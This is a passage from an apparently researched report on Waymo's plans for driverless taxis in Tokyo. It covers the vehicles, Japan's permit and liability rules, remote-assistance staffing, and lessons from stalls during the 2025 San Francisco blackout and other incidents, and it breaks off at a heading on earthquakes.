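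The best-known outside endorsements come from rides in America. Hiromasa Nakano, then transport minister, praised how a Waymo car handled San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists, and hoped to see the same in Tokyo. Waymo quotes him as calling Tokyo's streets "unique", which is a reason not to assume the cars will drive as well there. The president of JR East had also ridden in the United States. Kawanabe, a partner rather than an outsider, was won over by a ride in Phoenix. There seems to be no published independent assessment of how the cars drive in Tokyo.

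The companies have reported no crash or injury in the Tokyo tests. This is mildly reassuring, because the Japanese press would probably have reported a serious collision involving such a conspicuous car. But the cars may have had minor contacts or near misses, for which the companies have released no log. The clean record also partly reflects the skill of the professional drivers, who were ready to brake.

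### The Jaguar and the Toyota

The I-Pace is a battery-electric SUV that Waymo has used for years in its American service. It carries the older of Waymo's two sensor sets. Jaguar no longer makes the model, so Waymo could add I-Paces to the Tokyo fleet only by moving cars from elsewhere or drawing on its stock.

Toyota is a longer-term source of cars. In April 2025 Toyota and Waymo reached a preliminary agreement to develop automated driving together and promote its use, including in cars that people own. The Washington Examiner's *Toyota launches partnership with Waymo over self-driving taxis* reported that Toyota would test Waymo's system in Woven City, a town Toyota has built near Mount Fuji. The 30 October 2026 announcement of the next step doesn't mention the town.

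That announcement (Toyota, 2026) concerns the bZ4X, an electric SUV about the same size as the I-Pace. Toyota will build the cars and fit Waymo's hardware at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, whereas Waymo has added its equipment to finished Jaguars at a separate site in Arizona. The bZ4X will have generous rear legroom, a powered tailgate and automatic doors, which Tokyo's taxi passengers already expect. Britain is to follow Japan, which makes sense because both countries need right-hand-drive cars. The news agency Jiji Press reported in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) that Toyota also plans to make passenger cars in 2028 with a self-driving system that uses Toyota's own AI.

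News organisations disagreed about what will happen in 2027. Jiji reported that Toyota would launch Japan's first driverless taxis that year, and News On Japan also reported that a taxi service would start. Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, described only tests. Differences between the English and Japanese press releases help explain the disagreement. In the English version, the companies will begin "initial operations to test and validate" the cars. The Japanese version, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), describes initial operations "including" tests and validation, under a headline about starting to operate the bZ4X that Waymo's robotaxis will use. A reader of the Japanese could reasonably expect passengers in 2027, but Moon's reading is safer because the companies promise none in either version.

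The release doesn't establish which car the Tokyo service will start with either. It mentions neither GO nor Nihon Kotsu, and the September announcement named no model. Nakano saw a third candidate, the Zeekr RT, in San Francisco, where Waymo described it as its next vehicle platform, but neither announcement gives it a role in Japan.

The Jaguar looks more likely to carry the first passengers, because it has been in Tokyo since 2025, while the Toyota only starts its tests in 2027. In its copy of the release, Waymo (2026) also describes the Toyota fleet as leading to Japan's first "domestically manufactured" driverless ride-hailing service, which allows for an earlier service with imported cars. Jiji's report left out that qualification.

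Changing cars later would mean more testing. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it expands into a new area or introduces a new vehicle platform, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The maps and much of what the software has learned about Tokyo's traffic would carry over from the Jaguar. But the Toyota bZ4X brakes and steers differently, and its sensors will sit in different places, so they will record the same cyclist slightly differently. The differences would be greater if the Toyota carries Waymo's newer sensor set, which the release doesn't specify. If the service opens early in 2027, it will probably start with some of the existing Jaguars, and the Toyotas will matter most for the growth to around 100 cars. If it opens late in the year, the Toyotas are more likely to be in service from the first day.

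## Which permits does a taxi without a driver need in Japan?

A driverless taxi service in Japan needs three approvals, each under a different law. The transport ministry approves the car's automated system and sets its operating conditions. A prefectural public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the local police, issues the permit to operate the car without a driver. The ministry must also approve the use of driverless cars in a taxi business. Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu have not announced any of these approvals for Tokyo.

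| Approval | Law | Who decides | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Road Transport Vehicle Act | Transport ministry or its regional bureau | Is the system safe under the stated conditions? |
| Driving | Road Traffic Act | Prefectural public safety commission | Can the operator run the car without a driver and deal with crashes and breakdowns? |
| Business | Road Transportation Act | Transport ministry or its regional bureau | Are passengers as safe as in a taxi with a driver? |

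Applicants need the vehicle approval before they can get the driving permit, and they need both before they can get the business permit. 国土交通省's *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024), an overview by the transport ministry, put the time for reviews and paperwork at about 11 months and set a target of two months. The companies can save some time by preparing the applications in parallel.

### Approving the vehicle

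Article 41 of the Road Transport Vehicle Act covers the equipment that replaces the driver. According to *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, the Act defines this equipment as sensors, computers and software that do all the perceiving, predicting, deciding and operating under conditions the minister sets for each system. The equipment must also include a recorder that shows whether the system was on.

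Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) added rules on automated driving systems and protection against hacking to its vehicle safety standards in 2020, as its *道路運送車両の保安基準等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2020) explains. Under the basic standard, an automated system must not endanger other traffic while it is on, and it must keep the people in the car safe.

A working group that advises the ministry proposed four more precise principles in 交通政策審議会's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025):

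- The car obeys the Road Traffic Act.
- It causes no crash as long as other road users obey the Act too.
- If they don't, it still avoids a crash as far as possible.
- If a crash is unavoidable, it limits the harm as far as possible.

Under this approach, the applicant identifies dangerous situations the car could meet, then uses simulations and test tracks to show that it handles each one at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Waymo's best-known safety figures instead compare its crash rate over many miles with that of human drivers in general. A low average rate would help Waymo's case, but the ministry could still find that the car handles a particular situation badly.

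Obeying every traffic rule can also be difficult on crowded streets, where human drivers often bend the rules to get past an obstacle. *自動運転における道路交通法の解釈に関する警察の取組* (2026), a presentation by the National Police Agency, describes talks to clarify how traffic rules apply to automated cars.

The applicant proposes the operating conditions, which can include places, weather, speeds and anything else the system depends on, such as remote staff. 国土交通省's *走行環境条件の付与の実施要領* (2020), which sets out the procedure, requires technical evidence for these conditions and proof that the system meets the safety standards under them. The applicant must also show that the organisation managing the car can handle cybersecurity.

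Officials base their decision on the application and its attachments. They check that the system is safe under the proposed conditions, that the conditions are clear and foreseeable, and that they don't involve breaking the law, for example by speeding. The approval document lists the conditions and states whether the system needs a driver. The ministry must refuse if the evidence is insufficient, or if it has good reason to suspect that someone will use the car in breach of its obligations. It can cancel an approval that the applicant obtained with false information. The procedure sets no deadline for a decision.

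A carmaker seeking approval for a whole model applies to the minister, as does an importer using a special procedure for foreign cars. Anyone adding an automated system to a car already in use applies to the regional transport bureau. Waymo would probably apply to the Kantō bureau for its Jaguars, because they have been on Tokyo's roads since 2025. The bureau can accept test results from a public laboratory, or a document in which the maker of the car or system certifies that it meets the standards, so Waymo could supply much of the proof itself. Toyota could apply to the minister for approval of the bZ4X as a new model.

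The ministry stays involved after approval because Waymo regularly improves its driving software. A company needs the minister's permission to send cars an update over a network if the update could make them stop meeting the safety standards. Waymo will have to work out with the ministry which updates need permission. A slow process could delay safety fixes as well as new features.

### Permitting the driving

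Since April 2023, Article 75-12 of the Road Traffic Act has allowed operators to run vehicles without a driver, legally called specified automated operation, if they have a permit from the public safety commission of each prefecture involved. Tokyo's commission would decide on a service within the city. If the cars also went to Yokohama or Narita airport, the operator would need a permit from the Kanagawa or Chiba commission too.

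*特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024), a guide for applicants from the police agency (警察庁), requires a plan that identifies every car by its registration and chassis numbers, shows the route on a map, and gives the days and hours of operation. The plan must also state who will travel and in what weather the service will stop. Terms like "daytime" and "no bad weather" are too vague. While driving itself, each car must display the Japanese words for "automated operation in progress" at the front and back, on a sign that turns on and off with the automated driving system.

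The guide suits a bus better than a taxi. It suggests using a timetable to specify the hours, and it doesn't explain how to describe the route of a car that goes wherever its passengers ask. The natural solution seems to be a map of all the streets the cars may use, with service at all hours. Tokyo's commission would have to accept this or ask for something narrower.

The commission has limited room to refuse. As 埼玉県公安委員会's *審査基準* (2023), the criteria used in neighbouring Saitama Prefecture, make clear, it must grant the permit if the plan meets five legal criteria and the applicant is not disqualified. In simplified form, the criteria are:

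1. The car is capable of specified automated operation.
2. The plan keeps within the car's operating conditions.
3. The operator can carry out its duties smoothly and reliably, including after a crash.
4. The service won't seriously obstruct other traffic.
5. It carries people or goods and benefits local residents.

The rule on obstruction could be hard to meet on Tokyo's narrow side streets. The commission considers whether cars would often stop for safety, stand still for a long time or drive much more slowly than surrounding traffic. It also checks how quickly staff could reach a stranded car.

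The requirement to benefit residents should be easier to meet. Acceptable evidence under the guide includes a copy of the taxi business application and records of earlier trials or of meetings with residents. Before deciding, the commission also asks the mayors of the municipalities on the route for their opinions. In central Tokyo these would be ward mayors, seven if the service covered the whole trial area. They have no veto, but an objection could lead the commission to ask for changes.

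Tokushima Prefecture's *審査基準・処分基準* (2023) sets 45 days as the standard time in which its commission aims to decide. These rules follow a national model, so Tokyo's standard is probably the same. The period normally excludes the time an applicant spends correcting its documents.

Permission to change the plan also has a standard processing time of 45 days. If the operator replaces a car without changing the size of the fleet, it only has to notify the commission. Adding cars requires permission, as would serving new streets or introducing another model. The Tokyo partners plan to expand gradually, so they will probably need several permissions.

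If an operator breaks the rules, the commission normally orders it to fix the problem. In Osaka, 大阪府警察's *特定自動運行実施者への指示の基準* lets the commission halt the service until the operator has done so. The commission usually suspends or revokes a permit only if the operator disobeys such an order. 大阪府警察's *特定自動運行の許可の取消し、許可の効力の停止の基準* allows immediate action in more serious cases, such as repeated deliberate breaches. A company that loses its permit in one prefecture can't get another anywhere in Japan for five years. The ban also covers companies run by people who were officers of that company at the time of the breach.

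These rules also affect the last stage of Waymo's testing. Trials with a safety driver in the seat don't need a permit for specified automated operation, but trips with an empty driver's seat do. If the rides are free, the partners don't need the ministry to approve the business, but they would still have to show how the transport benefits residents, which is hard if only Waymo's employees can ride. The simplest solution may be to get a permit for the planned public service and use it for employees' rides first.

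### Approving the business

Carrying passengers for money requires a licence under the Road Transportation Act. Nihon Kotsu already has one because it runs taxis, but it must get the transport ministry's approval to use driverless cars. The ministry adapted the rules in 2023. As 国土交通省's *道路運送法施行規則等の一部を改正する省令等について* (2023) explains, a company that replaces drivers must keep transport as safe as before. For example, it must appoint staff to do the driver's other duties. Like any taxi company, it also needs approval for its fares.

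The harder issue is how much of the work a taxi company may leave to a technology company. Under the 2023 rules, an outside company without a taxi licence could do only routine tasks, such as opening the doors or taking the first steps after a crash. It had to wait for the taxi company's instructions on anything that required judgement. The boundary between routine tasks and those requiring judgement was unclear, and the ministry had no criteria for approving wider outsourcing.

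A ministry notice of 31 March 2025 filled this gap. The transport council's working group, which did the preparatory work, recommended that a task count as routine if the companies agree in advance, in the driving plan or a manual, exactly how to handle it. Some tasks would remain off limits. With the ministry's permission, a taxi company can also hand over all management of driverless operation to a contractor. The contractor must either hold the permit for specified automated operation or appear in the permit holder's plan, and it must be as capable of ensuring safety as a taxi company. It must report to the taxi company every day, follow its safety instructions and consult it about any event the plan doesn't cover.

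This gives the Tokyo partners at least two options. Nihon Kotsu could hold both the taxi licence and the driving permit and use Waymo as a supplier, or Waymo could hold the driving permit and manage the cars' operation for Nihon Kotsu. The companies have not said which they will choose. Huanqiu reports that Nihon Kotsu will run daily operations, which fits the first option slightly better, but Waymo also supplies the systems that manage the fleet.

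Either way, the taxi company remains responsible to the ministry and to passengers. If Waymo broke the rules as a contractor, the ministry could ban cars from the road. It could also suspend or revoke Nihon Kotsu's taxi licence and its permission to outsource. Nihon Kotsu therefore has a strong reason to supervise Waymo closely, even though inspecting the driving software is harder for it than retraining a driver.

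### The changes proposed in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the ministry proposed changes to the vehicle rules. It is accepting comments until 19 December and plans to publish the final rules on 25 December. Most will take effect two days later, but important parts on automated systems will start on 30 January 2027. As of early December, the ministry has not made a final decision.

The main change would be to adopt UN Regulation No. 185, the first international standard for Level 4 cars. A UN forum on vehicle rules agreed on it in June 2026, according to 国土交通省's *日本が主導した世界初の自動運転システムの国際基準が合意* (2026). A 2020 standard covered only Level 3, mainly on motorways. The new one applies to vehicles including passenger cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

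The transport ministry's one-page summary of the international standards for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026), divides the requirements into three parts. The car must obey traffic rules, avoid collisions and stop safely when something fails. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, with clear responsibilities and procedures for finding and reducing risks. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them, correct problems early and report crashes and defects to the authorities.

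Japan would build these requirements into its procedure for setting operating conditions. Anyone seeking approval for a whole model would have to show that it meets the UN rules on safety management before and after launch. Anyone adding a system to cars already in use would have to meet similar requirements. The new requirements would therefore apply to Waymo's Jaguars even though they are already in Tokyo.

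The change should add to Waymo's paperwork more than it alters how the company works. Waymo already applies its own acceptance criteria before it opens in a new area, and can probably reuse much of the evidence, but it would have to present that evidence in a form that Japanese officials can check, and keep reporting to them. Its experience in America does not shorten the process. Japan will recognise approvals that other countries grant under Regulation No. 185, but the United States is not part of the UN agreement on mutual recognition.

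The ministry also proposed a new class for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h without their automated system. This class would include shuttles with no steering wheel or pedals, which staff might move around a depot with a portable controller. The ministry would drop or adapt rules that make sense only with a driver's seat, such as those on mirrors. Vehicles that carry only goods would also be exempt from rules on seats and seat belts.

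Waymo's Jaguars don't fall into this class. Nihon Kotsu's drivers have driven them around Tokyo by hand, so the cars can exceed 6 km/h without the system. The Toyota bZ4X is an ordinary production model with a driver's seat, so it will also fall outside the class unless Toyota removes or restricts the manual controls. Neither company has announced such a change. A related UN amendment, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives no exemptions to automated cars outside the new driverless categories, even while they are driving themselves. Waymo's cars will therefore have to meet the ordinary rules on mirrors and steering, as the original models already do. The new class would affect Waymo only if it brought a car without normal controls to Japan.

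### Who answers for a crash

If a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim compensation under Japan's law on compensation for car accidents from the car's "operator", meaning whoever controls the car's use and benefits from it. The transport council's working group concluded that the operator is the taxi company, whether it runs the driverless cars itself or hires a contractor. In Tokyo that would most likely be Nihon Kotsu. Passengers are not operators because they neither control the car nor profit from the trip.

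The operator can escape liability only by proving three things:

- It took proper care.
- The victim or another outsider was at fault.
- The car had no defect or malfunction.

This is very hard to do for a driverless car. Proper care includes making sure that the contractor updates the software and maps, repairs the car and checks the remote monitoring equipment. If Waymo, as the contractor, neglected one of these tasks, Nihon Kotsu would still have to pay. Wrong map data or a lost connection would not excuse Nihon Kotsu either, because the car must be able to cope with both.

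The pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that a line of software caused the injury. Nihon Kotsu or its insurer can pay first and then try to recover the money from Waymo or the carmaker, if a fault on their side caused the crash. The contract between Waymo and Nihon Kotsu could settle how they share these costs, but the companies haven't published it. The compensation law covers only death and injury, so the owner of a damaged bicycle or shop window would have to claim under ordinary civil law.

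Criminal liability, by contrast, depends on personal fault. In Japan, only individuals can be guilty of causing death or injury by negligence. According to the transport ministry's overview, a court would ask whether a particular person could have foreseen and prevented the danger. That person might be a supervisor who ignored an alarm, a mechanic who left a sensor faulty or a manager who released software despite a known danger. Companies can face fines for breaking some duties under the traffic and vehicle laws.

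If an AI system makes an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, there may be nobody to convict. Supporters of driverless cars can argue that this is fair, since compensation doesn't depend on a conviction and punishing an engineer for an unforeseeable error would prevent little. Bereaved families may still find it hard to accept that nobody is to blame. Fear of prosecution may also lead people to withhold information that could prevent the next crash.

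For this reason, the working group wanted safety investigators who are independent of the police and don't assign blame. The police investigate possible crimes. A committee at ITARDA, a private foundation that analyses traffic accidents, investigates the causes of automated-vehicle crashes, but nobody has to cooperate with it. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, and some people involved, such as crash victims, had not given it full accounts.

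The group proposed giving crash investigations to a body like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates air, rail and shipping accidents and can demand reports and evidence. It would examine crashes involving automated driving at Level 3 or above that killed or seriously injured someone, or could have. It would also examine dangerous offences, such as running a red light, even if no crash occurred. Investigators would question foreign companies through their Japanese partners, so Nihon Kotsu might have to get information from Waymo.

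Japan had not yet completed this system in July 2026. That month, デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), a government plan for new transport services, called for it to be set up soon. A driverless taxi service could open before the system exists. After a serious crash, the public might then have to rely on a police inquiry, voluntary cooperation and whatever information Waymo chose to release.

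### California and the earlier Japanese permits

California also divides the decisions between agencies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles permits the testing and public use of driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission permits companies to carry passengers in them. The state has separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one and public service, so companies have a clearer sequence of steps than in Japan. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, whereas Japan's ministry examines the automated system before it goes into service. Cities have little power in either system. San Francisco objected to the expansion of Waymo's paid driverless service in 2023, but the state commission approved it.

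Japan issued its first Level 4 permit in 2023, for a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Small electric carts there follow a cable buried under a path on a former railway line, at no more than 12 km/h. Their operating conditions rule out driving at night, in thick fog, or in rain or snow heavy enough to hide people from the sensors.

Even this small project needed several organisations. A national research institute applied for the vehicle approval because a consortium could not. Yamaha Motor built the carts and Mitsubishi Electric the automated system. A local company partly funded by the town held the driving permit and provided the staff, while the town was responsible for the transport service. The partners in Tokyo will also have to decide which company applies for each approval and takes on its duties.

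The ministry approved the carts on 30 March 2023, and Fukui's commission granted the driving permit on 11 May. The permit system had started on 1 April, so the commission took less than six weeks. If the 11 months the ministry gave for earlier reviews is typical, the vehicle approval probably took most of the time.

By May 2026, commissions had granted 12 driving permits, including one in Tokyo's Ōta ward. デジタル社会推進会議 describes most of the country's projects as short trials or services in small areas. Many of the projects chosen for government support still needed a person to take over at difficult points, such as right turns at junctions and parked cars. The permits so far have gone to buses and shuttles on fixed routes, so officials have some experience with the forms and staff duties, but they have not yet approved a car that chooses its own route through hundreds of city streets.

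## Who does the rest of a taxi driver's job?

A driverless taxi service divides the non-driving parts of a driver's job among software, passengers, remote staff and local crews. Japanese law requires the operator to appoint people for some of this work, such as responding to crashes. Waymo already has staff for most of it in the United States, but they have struggled when many cars needed help at once.

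### A taxi driver's other tasks

Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu have not published a full list of who will do what in Tokyo. The table shows a likely division of the work, based on Waymo's American service and Japan's rules.

| Task | Who or what would do it |
|---|---|
| Finding a legal place to stop | Driving software, with staff to move a badly parked car |
| Loading luggage | The passenger |
| Helping a wheelchair user aboard | An attendant who joins the trip, or the driver of an ordinary taxi |
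| Dealing with illness | Remote staff, who talk to the passenger and call an ambulance |
| Settling disputes | Remote staff, or the police if necessary |
| Returning lost property | Depot staff |
| Talking to police and firefighters | Remote staff, then a local crew |
| Cleaning, charging and daily checks | Depot staff |

Japan's usual penalty for abandoned cars applies when a driver has left the vehicle, so it doesn't cover a car that never had a driver. Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explain in a circular on the national rules that staff must instead act immediately to move or re-park a driverless car that has stopped illegally.

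Illness is harder to handle from a distance. Passengers who feel unwell can call for help unless they have fainted. A human driver would probably notice that, but remote staff would have to be looking at the right camera or get an alert from software.

After a crash, it may take several minutes for anyone from the company to arrive. According to the Kagoshima circular, a public safety commission can therefore require the operator to ask passengers to help the injured and keep the road safe. The commission can also require measures to make passengers wear seat belts and check for traffic before opening a door.

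Wheelchair users stand to gain least from the first cars. The driver of a JPN Taxi can set up a ramp and secure the wheelchair, but the Jaguar I-Pace has no ramp, and Toyota has not announced one for the bZ4X. Shin Kato (2023), of the Japanese research institute AIST, suggested that staff could ride along on some trips to help disabled passengers who give notice. That would work for a planned hospital visit but not when someone needs a taxi immediately. In some American cities, Waymo's app has offered accessible vehicles with human drivers, and GO could do the same with the ordinary taxis on its app. Blind passengers would lose a driver's help in finding the car or the right entrance, but they would also avoid drivers who refuse guide dogs.

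Police officers also have no driver to wave out of the way. In early 2026, a Waymo car blocked a street in Austin, Texas, as emergency crews responded to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that an officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated system and drive into a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole incident lasted under three minutes. That is quick for a recovery, but it took an officer away from the response to the shooting.

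### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), describe what happens when a car asks for remote assistance:

1. The software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, it may ask which lane they close. It sometimes asks even when it could confidently carry on.
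2. The request goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the problem.
4. The assistant answers the question, tells the car to use a certain lane or, in the most complex cases, suggests a path.
5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
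6. The assistant moves on to the next request, which may come from a different car.

Assistants take seconds on average to answer a car's request, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before they reply. Assistants also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

If the connection fails, the car can continue to a suitable place and pull over. If the connection works but every assistant is busy, the car may wait, sometimes in the middle of the road. If it can't set off again, a roadside crew has to drive it away.

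Waymo's assistants do not steer the cars. The nearest exception is a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. An experienced assistant can prompt the car to creep off the road at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

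Japanese law treats a remote person as a driver if their job is to operate the steering or brakes as conditions require, even if the car is empty. Waymo's usual method of giving the car advice should not make its remote staff drivers, but the 2 mph tool might. Japanese rules do allow remote driving after automated operation has ended, sometimes with a separate permit for unusual use of the road.

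### Waymo's remote staff and their critics in Congress

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

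The average doesn't measure each assistant's workload, because some cars are parked and others need no help. Assistants also take requests from the whole fleet instead of watching a fixed group of cars. At the same ratio, 100 cars in Tokyo would need two or three assistants at a time, but a team that small could not handle a sudden rush of requests on its own.

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Markey, a Democratic senator, and Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, had raised concerns about the staff in the Philippines. Markey questioned seven self-driving companies and published the findings as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and the only one with many assistants who held no US driving licence. All seven refused to disclose how often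 their cars needed help.

Waymo replied that the overseas staff hold Philippine licences, learn American road rules and retrain every six months. Only a US-based Event Response Team handles crashes, police and other complex incidents. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

Markey's office also criticised the delay on the connection to the Philippines. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 for the American centres. This objection seems weak, because the research the office cited on the danger of delay concerned remote driving, in which a person must react to traffic in real time. The extra tenth of a second matters much less if an assistant is only deciding which lane some cones have closed.

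A stronger criticism is that assistants can give the cars bad advice. US federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies all said that their cars would reject dangerous suggestions, but this case shows that the software's check can fail. An assistant's knowledge of local rules therefore matters even though the assistant doesn't steer the car.

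Waymo told Markey that the number of requests was not "material" to understanding how well the system performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. The number still matters for judging whether the company has enough staff. Waymo called its detailed staffing ratios and request rates confidential. Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and said he was preparing a law to restrict the use of remote staff.

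For Tokyo, Waymo would need assistants who can read Japanese signs and know Japanese traffic rules. It plans to mix local and international staff as it expands abroad, but the Tokyo announcement doesn't say where the assistants will be based.

### The people Japanese law requires

Japanese law defines staff roles by the duties a driver used to have. The Road Traffic Act covers the supervisor and the person sent to a crash, while the rules for transport businesses cover the passenger safety attendant.

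| Role | Main duties | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of a specified automated operation (特定自動運行主任者) | Checks the monitoring equipment, ends the operation if it fails, and deals with stops and crashes | In the car or at a monitoring centre |
| Person sent to the scene (現場措置業務実施者) | Goes to a crash and removes dangers from the road | On standby near the service area |
| Passenger safety attendant (特定自動運行保安員) | Keeps passengers safe, including as they get in and out | In the car or at a distance |

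One person can be both supervisor and passenger safety attendant. If the supervisor rides in the car, nobody else has to be sent to crashes, but putting a supervisor in every taxi would defeat the purpose of a driverless service. Kato thought it would be difficult for someone supervising a fleet remotely to go to crashes as well.

The supervisor's work mostly begins when something interrupts a trip. If automated operation ends on a public road, the supervisor checks whether the police have given an order, an emergency vehicle needs to pass or the car has stopped illegally. If the car is on a level crossing, the supervisor must immediately alert the railway or the police and arrange to have the car moved.

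After a crash, a remote supervisor calls the fire service (which also runs ambulances in Japan), sends someone to the scene and reports to the police. The person at the scene might clear debris or move a damaged car. The law sets no arrival time, but the Kagoshima circular tells officials to check how long staff would take to reach any point on the route, and whether that is reasonable. In Tokyo this probably means several standby points, since a crew based by the bay could take a long time to reach Shinjuku in heavy traffic.

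The passenger safety attendant's job depends on the service. On a bus, it includes making sure the doors are safe and the bus doesn't leave early. A taxi can automate some of this. A transport ministry panel paper from fiscal 2022 also listed daily vehicle checks, help for passengers after a crash and record-keeping among the tasks that remain when there is no driver. It proposed that staff who never drive need neither a driving licence nor the breath test that taxi drivers take.

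The monitoring centre must constantly receive clear video from all around the car and inside it, along with sound and the car's location. Staff must be able to talk to people in the car and on the street. The equipment must alert the supervisor at once if the signal stops, is seriously delayed or becomes too poor to use. But the rules don't require the centre to show every video all the time, so one supervisor can look after several cars without watching several sets of screens.

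The rules described in the Kagoshima circular set no maximum number of cars per supervisor. In Eiheiji, one person was responsible for three carts. Kato noted that, as of August 2023, no permit had allowed one person to monitor vehicles on different routes. A taxi fleet would go well beyond that precedent, because every car may be on a different street.

If Tokyo's commission accepted only three cars per supervisor, a fleet of 100 would need 34 supervisors on duty at once, compared with three at a ratio of 43 cars per supervisor. The commission's decision could therefore affect staffing more than any difference in how often the cars need help.

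### How this compares with Waymo's American practice

Waymo already does much of what Japan requires. Its Event Response Team deals with crashes and police, roadside crews collect stranded cars, and the company logs every exchange between an assistant and a car. California's Public Utilities Commission must also approve Waymo's passenger safety plan.

The main difference is that Waymo's assistants wait for requests, while a Japanese supervisor is responsible for a car throughout its trip. The operator must designate each supervisor and, if supervisors take turns, record who was on duty. Assistants in a worldwide pool could respond to requests from the cars, but they could replace the supervisor only if they met all the Japanese requirements.

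The supervisor would probably need to work in Japan. The circular doesn't state this outright, but the operator must give the monitoring centre's address, and police must be able to inspect the centre. The supervisor also has to talk to Japanese police and fire services in an emergency. The operator may use another company's employees, so either Nihon Kotsu or Waymo could provide the staff. Nihon Kotsu is a natural choice, especially for the crews who go to crashes, because it has experience with passengers and local streets.

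Japan is also stricter when monitoring fails. Waymo's American cars can keep driving to a good place to pull over, but in Japan the supervisor must end the automated operation immediately. If the connection is lost completely, the supervisor's command can't reach the car, so the car has to detect the failure and stop safely by itself. The partners will have to agree with the authorities on how far it may drive to find a suitable place.

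### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm it was safe to go, and the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

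Remote help can break down suddenly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. They can keep up with 500 requests an hour, but if 900 arrive each hour, 600 will be waiting after two hours, and the next car will wait an hour for an answer. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can lead to more requests for help.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reported that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. This figure is probably too high, since Fortune (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet only in the hundreds. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* said Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times.

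Staff or emergency crews had to move at least 63 Waymo cars by hand. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo had told California's regulator about only a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

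The emergency hotline also failed. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer. Waymo paused the service, had its cars park and brought them back to depots in groups. It had resumed normal service by the following evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. It also trained hotline staff, began sorting incidents by urgency and promised an open line to the city during large events. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo admitted it had performed badly. It would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff to respond.

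The next major failure had a different cause. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo's cars struggled with the crowds and closed-in traffic, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars were stuck in the event's only parking area. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), dozens stalled and several ran out of charge.

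To avoid this, the cars needed to leave before the roads filled up, with enough charge for a long delay. Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have prevented it. Lurie asked California to make companies prove they are ready for major events. Waymo pointed to other large events it had served successfully and promised to work with the city, but it named no specific changes in its reply to KQED.

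Cars can also trap one another. A Stanford CIS commentary on the power cut noted that staff may need to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. The head of San Francisco's firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line gets stuck, those behind it stop too.

### An earthquake, a typhoon or a network failure in Tokyo

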